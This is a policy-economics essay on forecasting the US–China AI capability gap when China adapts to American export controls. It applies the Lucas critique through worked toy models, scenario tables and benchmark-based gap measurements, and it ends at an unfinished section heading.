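# Forecasting the US–China AI gap when China adapts to the policy being evaluated

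## What these forecasts predict and the policies they are used to judge

The US–China AI gap is the distance between the best American and the best Chinese AI models, and analysts usually state it in months. They forecast it mainly to judge policy. Export controls on the best American chips look worthwhile if they will keep China well behind, but if China will catch up anyway, they seem to lose American companies sales for little benefit. People who want AI research to go more slowly use the same forecasts to estimate how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead. But Chinese firms and officials respond to American policy. They rent chips abroad, smuggle them or build their own, and they do more or less of each as the rules change. A forecast based on their behaviour under the old rules can therefore be wrong under new ones. The economist Robert Lucas made the same point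 about economic policy in 1976.

The newest of those rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close that route. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will supply a "significant" volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of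 computing power, at one data centre or across several that work as a linked whole. An Nvidia H100, which became the industry's yardstick in 2023, scores about 15,800 on that measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run takes.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions of their own. The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies there with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau also left chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a Chinese designer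 falls outside the controls.

The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's aim as stopping firms from getting round existing limits through third countries. The effect on the gap depends on decisions nobody has made yet. The Bureau will review licence applications case by case, so it may grant many or few. Chinese firms may spread their rentals over unlinked sites that each stay under the threshold, or turn to smuggled chips or Huawei's. They may also buy more of Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, which Washington has allowed into China under licence since January. Within a week of the announcement, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported actual or expected delays at two Chinese labs, Z.AI and Moonshot,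 but a delay in the first quarter of 2027 is weak evidence of where China will be in 2029.

### What the gap measures

The *capability gap* is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. There are two ways to measure it, and the results can diverge.

The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. If the best Chinese model today matches the best American model of last May, and it is December, that gap is seven months. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. If China will match today's best American model next December, that gap is twelve months. Write L(t) for the capability of the best American model at time t and F(t) for that of the best Chinese one. Then the backward-looking gap b and the forward-looking gap f satisfy

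F(t) = L(t − b) and F(t + f) = L(t).

Analysts can measure b now, at least roughly, by comparing test scores and release dates, but they have to forecast f because it refers to a Chinese model that does not exist yet. The value of f will be the backward-looking gap on the day that model appears, so it equals today's b only if that gap has not changed by then.

The difference between the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps matters most when the leader slows down. Suppose China is seven months behind on 1 January, when American labs stop all progress, and Chinese labs continue along the path American labs took, at the same speed. On 1 July, the best Chinese model matches the American frontier of 1 December, seven months earlier, so the backward-looking gap is still seven months. The forward-looking gap is one month, because Chinese labs need only one more month to reach the point where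 American labs stopped. Someone who tracked only the backward-looking gap would see no change until China had caught up.

The *compute gap* is the AI computing capacity available to American firms divided by that available to Chinese firms, so a gap of 6 means American firms have six times as much. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, which count each chip by its computing power relative to the H100. A thousand chips half as powerful as the H100 make 500 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory speed, which also limits what a chip can do with a large model. The compute gap contributes to the capability gap, but how much is disputed, partly because of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that distills an American model gets some of the benefit of American computing capacity without owning any of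 it.

*Pacing* means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed. For example, a lab is pacing if it could train its next model in three months but takes nine to leave time for safety tests.

### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask for "a forecast of the gap" may want any of three things.

A reader may want to know how large the gap will be in 2028, for example. The gap depends partly on American policy, so a forecaster has to predict that too. A forecast of a nine-month gap may be based on tighter controls or on a deal that loosens them, and unless the forecaster says which, the forecast cannot help anyone choose between the two.

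A minister or legislator usually needs to compare the gap under one policy with the gap under another. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group (2 December 2026), makes this comparison for the compute gap. In one scenario, President Trump takes a transactional line and lets Chinese firms rent American computing through the big US cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, act against smuggling and revoke the H200 licences. The US–China compute ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 under the transactional line, but rises from 6 to 12 that year under strict enforcement. By 2030 the result depends heavily on the *domestic ramp*, the growth of China's own AI chip production.

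| Compute gap in 2030 (Rhodium Group) | Weak domestic ramp | Strong domestic ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

In both columns, strict enforcement widens the gap, by a factor of more than three if the ramp is weak and by two thirds if it is strong. But comparing policies within a column assumes that China's chip production grows at the same rate whichever policy Washington picks. Nvidia's former chief Jensen Huang and others who favour looser rules argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance faster. If they are entirely right, loose rules with a weak ramp should be compared with strict rules with a strong one, and the gap is 5 in both cases. Strict rules would then give the United States a larger lead in the late 2020s but no extra lead by 2030. The truth could lie anywhere between these two comparisons, depending on *adaptation*,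 meaning any change in China's behaviour that the policy causes, including changes made in anticipation.

The gap that would result if Washington chose strict rules is a different quantity from the gap usually observed when the rules were strict. If Washington tightens the rules whenever China looks close, the record will show strict rules alongside small gaps, and a careless reader will conclude that strict rules shrink the gap.

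Lastly, people may want to know how much of today's gap past policy caused. That takes a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) builds one for chipmaking. It argues that if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received an advanced lithography machine in 2019, would probably have bought more, and could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The steps are debatable, but this is the right kind of argument. For AI models, the same commentary concludes that chip controls have not seriously slowed China because Chinese and American models score about the same on benchmarks, but it does not estimate how Chinese models would have scored without the controls.

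That does not follow, because without the controls Chinese labs might have been level or ahead, so a close score is compatible with a large effect as well as with none. The commentary itself reports that the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek described access to chips as his greatest difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with controls that made no difference. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes the same mistake when it infers that the controls have limited force from the quality of the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba built under them. Its broader case for loosening rested on AI progress having plateaued, a premise that models released since then have made outdated. A wide gap would not prove that controls work either, because American firms might have led by as much without them.

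### Two kinds of forecast

A *reduced-form forecast* extends a pattern in past data without modelling why the actors behaved as they did. For example, a forecaster might measure how long Chinese models took to match each record set by an American model, then assume that future delays will equal the average. This may work very well while the rules stay the same, because the average already reflects everything Chinese firms do to keep up, including renting chips abroad. But if renting starts to require a licence, the forecaster cannot separate the effect of renting from the rest of the average.

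A *structural forecast* comes from a model of the actors' aims, constraints and choices. For example, the forecaster might model a Chinese lab that wants the best model its budget will buy and chooses among rented, licensed, smuggled and Huawei chips, each with its own price and risk. The forecaster represents the November rule as a higher price for renting and works out what the lab would do instead. Repeating this for each policy gives a *reaction function*, which maps each policy the rival might face to its response. The lab's mix of chips changes with the policy, but the model's parameters, such as how quickly a chip factory can raise its output or how much a lab will pay to avoid a delay, are supposed to stay the same. The forecaster has to estimate these parameters from a few years of patchy data on firms with strong reasons to hide what they are doing, and a structural model with bad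 parameters can easily do worse than an average.

### The rules since 2022

Either kind of forecast has to reckon with the *policy regime*, the set of rules in force while the data came in. For AI chips it has changed often:

- **7 October 2022.** The Bureau restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, of equipment for making advanced chips, and of parts for supercomputers. According to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the equipment rules applied at once and the AI chip rules from 21 October.
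- **17 October 2023.** The Bureau added a limit on performance density, so that sellers could not slip under the first threshold with a redesigned chip. It also extended licensing to foreign branches of Chinese companies and to more than 40 further countries. Its *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022), which it later extended to cover these changes, sets them out. The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023.
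- **2 December 2024.** A further package, which the Bureau announced in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), aimed at China's ability to make advanced chips itself. It brought in controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), gives 31 December as the compliance date for most of it.
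- **April to August 2025.** On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to fit the earlier rules. NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and purchase commitments. In August the government granted licences for some H20 sales after all, which brought in only about $60 million.
- **8 December 2025.** President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau confirmed this on 13 January 2026 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), and the change took effect on 15 January. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits where they had presumed a refusal, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half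 of what its maker ships to American users.
- **19 November 2026.** The rule on overseas data centres took effect, four days after the Bureau released it.

A trend line that starts in October 2022 covers six sets of rules before the present one, and each of those six lasted less than fourteen months. Chinese labs were still using chips obtained under one set of rules when the next began, so even these short periods are not cleanly separate.

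The official dates of policies also don't always match what firms faced, so a forecaster who dates a regime by its press release will attribute some Chinese behaviour to the wrong rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. In between, exporters grew unsure whether the 2023 test based on headquarters still applied, and on 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to confirm that it did. Similarly, Brookings reported in late February 2026, eleven weeks after the president announced the H200 decision, that no chips had yet shipped.

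The US government also adapts, writing each round of rules partly in response to what Chinese buyers did, or might do, under the previous one. It wrote the 2023 density limit to prevent workarounds to the 2022 threshold. Alongside that limit, the Bureau asked for public comments on companies that rent out computing, and three years later it introduced licences for them.

### The policies at stake

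Two American policies depend most on these forecasts. One is tighter chip controls, which would mean enforcing the November rule, stopping smuggling, withdrawing the H200 licences and perhaps going further. To judge it, a forecaster has to compare the gap with and without the tighter controls, allowing for China's response in each case.

The other policy is pacing by the United States. The forward-looking gap matters most here because it is the time American labs could spend on safety before a Chinese model reached the level at which they had slowed down. This gap cannot be measured, and pacing could itself change it. Chinese labs might race to take the lead, or they might slow down as well, if only because they would have fewer new American models to distil. Rhodium Group describes a camp, in which the AI company Anthropic is prominent, that believes the United States can pace only if China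 slows in parallel and therefore wants the strictest controls available. That camp's case for pacing depends on the forecast of what the controls will do.

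## The Lucas critique and why it applies to a rival state

In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models to advise governments. The Federal Reserve had a model with hundreds of equations. Its staff ran the model under different monetary policies and put the results in a "menu" book, according to Chatelain and Ralf's *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020). Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that policymakers could learn nothing from such comparisons about each policy's effects, even if the model forecast the economy well.

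### Why estimates change when policy changes

The models took the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices, x is policy, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist put two paths for x into the equation and kept θ fixed.

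Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do next. Suppose the government announces an income tax rise that will last one year. Households cut their spending less than they would for a permanent rise, because they can draw on savings for a year. The share of after-tax income that they spend goes up immediately, so an economist who uses the old share will predict too large a fall in spending.

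Lucas therefore described policy as a rule, used λ for the numbers that define the rule, and let θ depend on λ:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)),

where η is the random part of policy. A new rule changes the path of x, which the standard method captures, and it also changes θ, which the standard method misses. For the US–China gap, y would include the capability of the best Chinese models, x would be American export rules, θ would describe how Chinese labs and chipmakers behave, and λ would be the policy regime.

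Lucas mainly argued against the belief that a government could lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently higher. In his model, a seller who gets a higher price cannot tell whether demand for her own product has risen or all prices have. She produces a little more in case demand for her product has risen. Surprise inflation therefore raises output, and past data seem to show a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. If the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it, and output returns to normal.

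Lucas called the first decade of forecasting with the big econometric models highly successful. He explained that forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors, so they followed the parameters θ as they drifted. This works for the next few quarters, but it gives no reason to trust the same equations about a policy that nobody has tried. Likewise, an analyst who refits a trend line after every Chinese model release may always be about right for the next six months, but that record would be little evidence about the gap during an American pause.

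Lucas acknowledged that the idea was older. The economist Jacob Marschak set out much of it in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953). Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, explains Marschak's reasoning through a tax on a good that no government has taxed before. With no earlier tax to study, an economist needs separate estimates of how buyers and sellers respond to prices, which past price movements may provide. She also needs a way to connect the tax to something that has varied before. That is easy in this case, because a tax at rate τ raises the buyer's price from P to P(1 + τ), and buyers should react to it as they would to any other price rise of that size. Heckman argues that without such a connection, past data cannot show what the tax would do.

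The November rule on overseas data centres has at least a partial connection of this kind. If licensing mostly makes renting more expensive, then how Chinese labs reacted to high rental prices in the past is useful evidence. A connection for pacing is much harder to find, because American labs have never deliberately stopped or slowed frontier development for long enough to see what Chinese labs do.

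### Lucas's example of a tax credit

The investment tax credit is the closest of Lucas's examples to an export control, because firms' reactions to both depend on how long they expect the measure to last. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such credits affected firms' equipment purchases, assuming that firms took every change as permanent. But governments that use a credit to fight a recession want firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy now instead of later.

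In Lucas's model a machine costs 1, and the government refunds a share Ψ of that through the credit, so the firm pays 1 − Ψ. A fraction δ of the machine wears out each year, and the firm's cost of capital is r. What is left of the machine next year is worth what a firm would then pay for a new one, which depends on next year's credit. Solving for the stock of machines that the industry wants, Lucas found that the credit changes it by

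B × [(1 + r)Ψ(t) − (1 − δ)E(Ψ(t+1))].

E(Ψ(t+1)) is the credit that firms expect next year, and B is a positive number that depends on demand for the product, the output of each machine and the profit tax. A higher credit this year makes firms want more machines, but a higher expected credit next year makes them want fewer now, because they can wait and claim the higher credit.

If firms believe the credit is permanent, then E(Ψ(t+1)) = Ψ and the expression equals BΨ(r + δ). With Lucas's figures of r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, this is 0.29BΨ.

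Now suppose that the government offers the credit for one year at a time, with five years between offers on average, and firms know this. When the credit is on, they expect none next year, so the stock they want is 1.14BΨ higher than if no credit ever came. When it is off, they see a one in five chance that it will return next year, so the stock they want is 0.17BΨ lower than if no credit ever came. Switching the credit on therefore raises the stock they want by 1.31BΨ, about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. If the credit came and went in alternate years, the effect would be about 7 times that of a permanent credit.

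The machines, the cost of capital and the firms' aims are the same in all these cases, and only the rule differs. An economist with perfect data on permanent credits would still get the temporary credit wrong by a factor of 4.5. (Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that slower adjustment would bring the figure down somewhat.)

Chip controls create the same problem. A Chinese lab has more reason to spend months rewriting its software for Huawei's chips if it expects the controls to last than if it expects to buy Nvidia chips freely next year. It is hard to know what labs expected, because Washington partly reversed itself on the H20 within months. Lucas thought that when policy changes follow no announced pattern, people learn of them only gradually, and economists cannot predict the response. He was more hopeful about predicting the response to rule changes that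 everyone discusses and understands beforehand.

### A worked example with a rival

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the critique affects a forecast of the gap. Let the United States advance one month per month, and measure Chinese progress in the same units. China's pace is

0.6c + 0.4e,

where c is the foreign computing capacity that Chinese labs can use and e is home effort, which covers domestic chips and everything else China does for itself. Both equal 1 at first, so China also advances one month per month, and the gap is steady at 7 months. Then an American control halves c.

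An analyst who extends the old trend still forecasts a gap of 7 months after three years. Another analyst, who knows the formula, sets c to 0.5 and leaves e at 1. This analyst forecasts that China's pace will fall to 0.7 and the gap will grow by 0.3 months a month, reaching 17.8 months after three years.

But China may respond. Suppose China keeps its home effort at 1 for six months, during which the gap widens to 8.8 months, and then raises that effort. If effort rises to 1.5, China's pace is 0.9 and the gap reaches 11.8 months at the end of the third year. If effort rises to 2, China's pace is 1.1, faster than America's, and the gap shrinks to 5.8 months. The forward-looking gap in the table assumes that China keeps the same pace, so it equals the backward-looking gap divided by that pace.

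| After three years | China's pace | Backward-looking gap (months) | Forward-looking gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend extended | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| c halved, e frozen at 1 | 0.7 | 17.8 | 25.4 |
| c halved, e rises to 1.5 | 0.9 | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| c halved, e rises to 2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The second analyst had the right formula and the right value of c but did worse than the first in both cases where China responded. If e rises to 2, the trend is off by 1.2 months, while the formula with e held fixed is off by 12 months. A forecaster who understands how chips turn into capability can still make large errors by treating the rival's choices as fixed. Many detailed projections of chip supply run this risk because they may model American policy in depth but take Chinese production from a separate forecast.

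If e rises to 1.9, the gap after three years is exactly 7 months, as the old trend predicted, but China is making nearly twice the home effort to keep it there. An observer might wrongly conclude that the control had done nothing and that Chinese behaviour had not changed. If Washington then lifted the control while e stayed at 1.9, China's pace would rise to 1.36 and it would close the gap in under 20 months.

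A rise in home effort after a control counts against the control only to the extent that the control caused it. Suppose China had already planned to raise its home effort, e, to 1.5 on the same date. Without the control, its pace would have been 1.2 from the seventh month, and the gap would have fallen to 1 month after three years. With the control, the gap is 11.8 months, so the control added 10.8 months. The analyst who froze e would have estimated the same effect, despite getting the gap itself wrong.

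It helps to write that part as a reaction function. Let home effort eventually become

e = 1 + φ(1 − c),

where φ is the strength of China's response. When c falls to 0.5, φ = 1 gives e = 1.5 and φ = 2 gives e = 2. The control takes 0.6(1 − c) from China's pace directly and gives back 0.4φ(1 − c), so it slows China in the long run only if φ is below 1.5. People who disagree about whether controls work are often disagreeing about φ, and knowing more about the effect of chips on model quality will not settle that.

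Heckman points out that Lucas compared economies that had fully adjusted to one policy or another, not the path between them. Export controls may provide much of their value during that adjustment. If China takes 18 months to raise e to 2, the gap after three years is 10.6 months instead of 5.8. China may also respond early. If it expects the control and raises e to 1.5 six months before the start, the gap has already fallen to 5.8 months when the control takes effect, and is 9.4 months three years later. The last months before the control would then be a misleading baseline for what would have happened without it.

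The weights are uncertain too. While c and e both stay at 1, the analyst cannot tell from the data that the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, because 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.9, fit the history equally well. If e is frozen and c is halved, the gap is 23.2 months with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but 8.8 months with 0.1 and 0.9. The analyst has to learn the weights from periods when c and e moved separately, or from engineering knowledge.

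The weights may also change with the rules, which is closer to Lucas's original point. The 0.6 partly reflects how carefully labs use foreign chips, and labs that are short of chips have more reason to write efficient code, drop marginal experiments and distil American models. If that raised the weight on foreign compute from 0.6 to 0.8, China's pace after the control would be 0.8 even with no extra home effort, and the gap would be 14.2 months instead of 17.8. Modelling e as a choice doesn't capture these responses, because they change the coefficients.

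### The case for simpler forecasts

Economists took the critique seriously. In 1982, Christopher Sims wrote in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* that academic macroeconomists regarded the conventional way of comparing policies as discredited. Sims nevertheless became the main defender of reduced-form forecasting. Much later, in *Monetary Policy Models*, he recalled that many economists had misread Lucas as showing that they had nothing useful to say about month-to-month policy.

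*Macroeconomics and Reality* (Sims, 1980) makes the core of the case for predicting policy effects from past data. It defines a structure as anything that stays fixed when policy changes, so a simple historical relationship can be structural. If a government has never taxed a good, economists need to know the supply and demand curves to predict the effect of a tax. If it has raised and lowered the tax many times, for reasons unrelated to the market for the good, they can predict the effect of the next change from the earlier ones. Sims added that policymakers rarely choose a new rule. They more often decide how to carry out the existing one, and projections from past data suit that job. But he agreed with Lucas that a government cannot choose rationally between rules unless its model includes how people form expectations.

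The chip controls fail part of Sims's test because Washington changes them partly in response to the gap itself. Fear that China is catching up is a standing reason to tighten them, so comparing past gaps under strict and loose rules can mislead. Chatelain and Ralf think Lucas overstated the critique, but they also think this kind of feedback, in which policy and the economy react to each other, is a real obstacle that economists should have worked harder to overcome.

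Sims's point about carrying out an existing rule has more force. Washington has closed loopholes so regularly since 2022 that one could argue the rule is "expect a new restriction every year or so". On this reading, Chinese firms understood the rule, the November 2026 measure is one more instance of it, and the trend in the gap already includes much of China's response to that measure.

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha devised a test for this idea in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003). They called a policy action modest if it is too small and ordinary to make people think the policy rule has changed. They compared an action's projected effect with the spread of effects from past policy surprises. An action whose effect is more than about two standard deviations from the average would probably make people revise their beliefs, and forecasts from the old data would become unreliable. They found that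 many actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that some modest actions still matter a good deal for the economy.

This suggests that trend forecasts of the gap can be trusted for modest policy changes but not for large ones. Raising or lowering the threshold for overseas data centres somewhat would probably be modest. Revoking all H200 licences and prosecuting smugglers on an unprecedented scale might not be, and an American pause certainly wouldn't be. Unfortunately, the policies people most want to evaluate are the large ones. The usual range of policy changes is also hard to measure, because the rules have changed only a handful of times.

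### How much the critique matters in practice

If people adapt as Lucas argued, the estimated coefficients in economists' equations should shift when policy shifts. The usual test takes an equation for some kind of behaviour, such as how much money people hold, and checks whether its coefficients changed when policy clearly did. If they stayed the same, the critique did not matter for that equation. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that the critique mattered empirically. A few years later, Heckman called the evidence that policy shifts alter the parameters of fitted models mixed at best, though he noted that the supply shocks of the 1970s had certainly disrupted them.

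Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which the critique mattered by design and ran the standard test for it on the simulated data (*Testing for the Lucas Critique*, 2001). With samples about as long as economists usually have, the test often failed to detect the problem. Failing to find shifting coefficients is therefore weak evidence that people did not adapt.

Data on the US–China gap are far thinner than the decades of quarterly figures that economists use. Each side releases a few leading models a year, benchmarks go out of date, and each set of chip rules has been in force only briefly. A steady trend through 2022–2026 could mean that Chinese firms changed very little, or that they made large changes that happened to cancel out, as in the hypothetical case where e rises to 1.9.

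Structural models, the alternative to simple forecasts, also have a poor record. Heckman reports that structural research has produced few stable parameters. Rust, who supports using theory, warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that there may be no parameters that stay fixed under every policy. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some models with explicit expectations were less stable across changes in monetary policy than simpler backward-looking ones. A model of Beijing's aims could easily be unstable too, since its author would have to guess how much China's leaders value AI progress relative to money, and those values may change when Washington imposes a control.

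Structural models also face a logical difficulty in evaluating a policy change. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, discusses an argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that the method Lucas favoured is open to his own criticism. The method treats a change of rule as something people never expected, but if economists are advising the government to change the rule, sensible people will already have given that some probability. Sims, in *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, describes the same tension between modelling policy decisions as part of the system and considering changes to them. Chinese officials can read American arguments for tighter controls, so China's current domestic effort already includes some response to controls that Washington has not yet imposed.

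More recent work tries to get the benefits of both approaches. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed that in a broad class of economic models, an analyst can work out the effects of a new policy rule without knowing the economy's full structure. She needs to know how the economy responded, under the old rule, to surprise changes in current policy and to news about policy at each future date. By combining enough of these responses, she can reproduce the path of policy that the new rule would have generated and calculate its effects. Under McKay and Wolf's assumptions, Lucas's objection does not apply to this estimate.

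One assumption is that responses are linear, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. Another is that people care about the rule only through the path of policy it leads them to expect. Lucas's sellers don't fit the second assumption, because they guess what a price rise means from how erratic policy has been. China doesn't fit it well either. If Beijing concludes that Washington wants to hold China back permanently, it may build chip factories even if the expected path of chip sales is unchanged. An analyst would also need to combine many surprises at different horizons, but the chip controls provide only a few.

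### When the one adapting is an opponent

Lucas's argument applies to anyone who makes choices based on the policy they expect, including Chinese labs, chipmakers and officials. But his examples concern millions of households and firms, and his model of inflation averages over many markets so that their peculiarities cancel out. When one government sets a budget, there are no other decisions to average over. Suppose, in the invented example, that Beijing is equally likely to choose e = 1.5 and e = 2. The average gap after three years is 8.8 months, but the actual gap will be either 11.8 or 5.8 months, and policymakers need to plan for both.

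A household also doesn't care whether the central bank reaches its inflation target. It adapts for its own reasons, and the policy may fail as a side effect. An opponent wants the policy to fail and will look for gaps in it.

Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied opponents who adapt to policy in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how each type of attack changed after governments introduced a new measure. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere followed. Hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors did nothing to prevent, rose. They also found that after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings declined while assassinations of officials outside them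 increased.

If Enders and Sandler had counted only hijackings, metal detectors would have looked like a clear victory over terrorism. Their reduced-form study detected the switch to other tactics because it measured several at once. Similarly, an analyst who judges the 2022 controls only by how many Nvidia chips reach Chinese territory might miss the chips that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia. A statistical study can therefore detect adaptation after it has happened if it tracks the alternatives. Predicting which alternative an opponent will choose after an unprecedented measure is much harder.

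The comparison with terrorists has limits. The terrorists belonged to many groups with different aims, and a group that gives up hijacking can plan a kidnapping within months, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. A control gains time when the response to it is partial and delayed.

Adaptation can also generally be expected to be incomplete, because the opponent usually had the alternative before the policy and did not prefer it. In the example, China could have raised e to 2 before any control, advanced at 1.4 months per month and caught up in 17.5 months. It presumably held back because home effort takes money and talent that it wanted for other things. Taking away foreign chips does not reduce the amount of either that home effort takes. It makes sense for China to respond with more home effort, but a rise large enough to leave it further ahead than it would have been without the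 control needs further explanation.

Supporters of looser controls offer two explanations. Each Chinese lab may prefer Nvidia chips while they are available, even though all of them would benefit in the long run from a strong domestic supplier. A control that forces them all to buy from Huawei could solve this coordination problem, which Beijing had failed to solve. A control may also change what China's leaders want by convincing them that dependence on American chips is dangerous. Whether either effect is strong enough to raise φ above 1.5 is a factual question that cannot be settled by Lucas's general argument.

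China's response combines the choices of many firms and individuals with those of a few officials. Brokers who smuggle chips and labs that choose between cloud providers react to prices much as Lucas's firms did, and there are enough of them for averages to be useful. A small group of officials decides on subsidies for chip factories and on whether to let firms buy the H200 at all. It would be reasonable to forecast the behaviour of brokers and labs from past responses and to treat the officials' decisions as a set of scenarios.

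Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take those citizens "into their confidence", which is awkward advice to follow against an opponent. A clear and lasting rule makes responses easier to predict, whether from American taxpayers or Chinese labs. But it also shows an opponent where the limits are, as the published threshold in the November rule does. Beijing, meanwhile, gains from making Washington believe that every control will speed up Chinese self-reliance, whether or not it will. China's statements about how it would respond are therefore strategic moves, and economists' models of races and coercion have to treat them that way.

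## Forecasts that extend the measured gap

The simplest reduced-form forecast draws a line through past measurements of the gap and extends it. How an analyst measures the gap and draws the line can shift the forecast by many months, or change whether it shows China catching up at all.

### From test scores to months

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark covers only a few skills, and the best models soon get nearly everything on it right, so analysts combine many of them. The usual method, item response theory, comes from exam design. It gives each model i a capability θ_i and each question j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

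p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. Fitting the formula to a large table of results puts all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test.

The research group Epoch AI uses a version of this method to combine 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and measures how long it has been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. This backward-looking gap averaged 7 months through 2025 and ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

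Small revisions to models' scores can change the measured gap by months. In Epoch AI's figures from around the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scored 144.6 points, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. Epoch's later figures put the same two models at 146.5 and 147.3. If a difference of less than a point counts as a match, the revision shortens China's lag that December by three or four months.

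The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, applies item response theory to tests it runs itself. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it similar to GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek had chosen the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any scores. On competition mathematics, V4 did about as well as OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

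Private tests matter because, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), benchmark questions leak into training data, developers tune models to do well on particular tests, and scores bunch up near the maximum. Mathematics benchmarks on which every leading model scores above 90% can hardly show a gap.

CAISI's next estimate of the gap was smaller. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so about six months behind. On cyber tasks it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a little over four months behind. Some of China's apparent two-month gain between April and June may come from changes to CAISI's tests. CAISI had dropped the abstract puzzles, on which V4 had done badly, and added a test of hacking skill. On the seven benchmarks outside cyber that both models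 took, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4.

### Why percentages mislead

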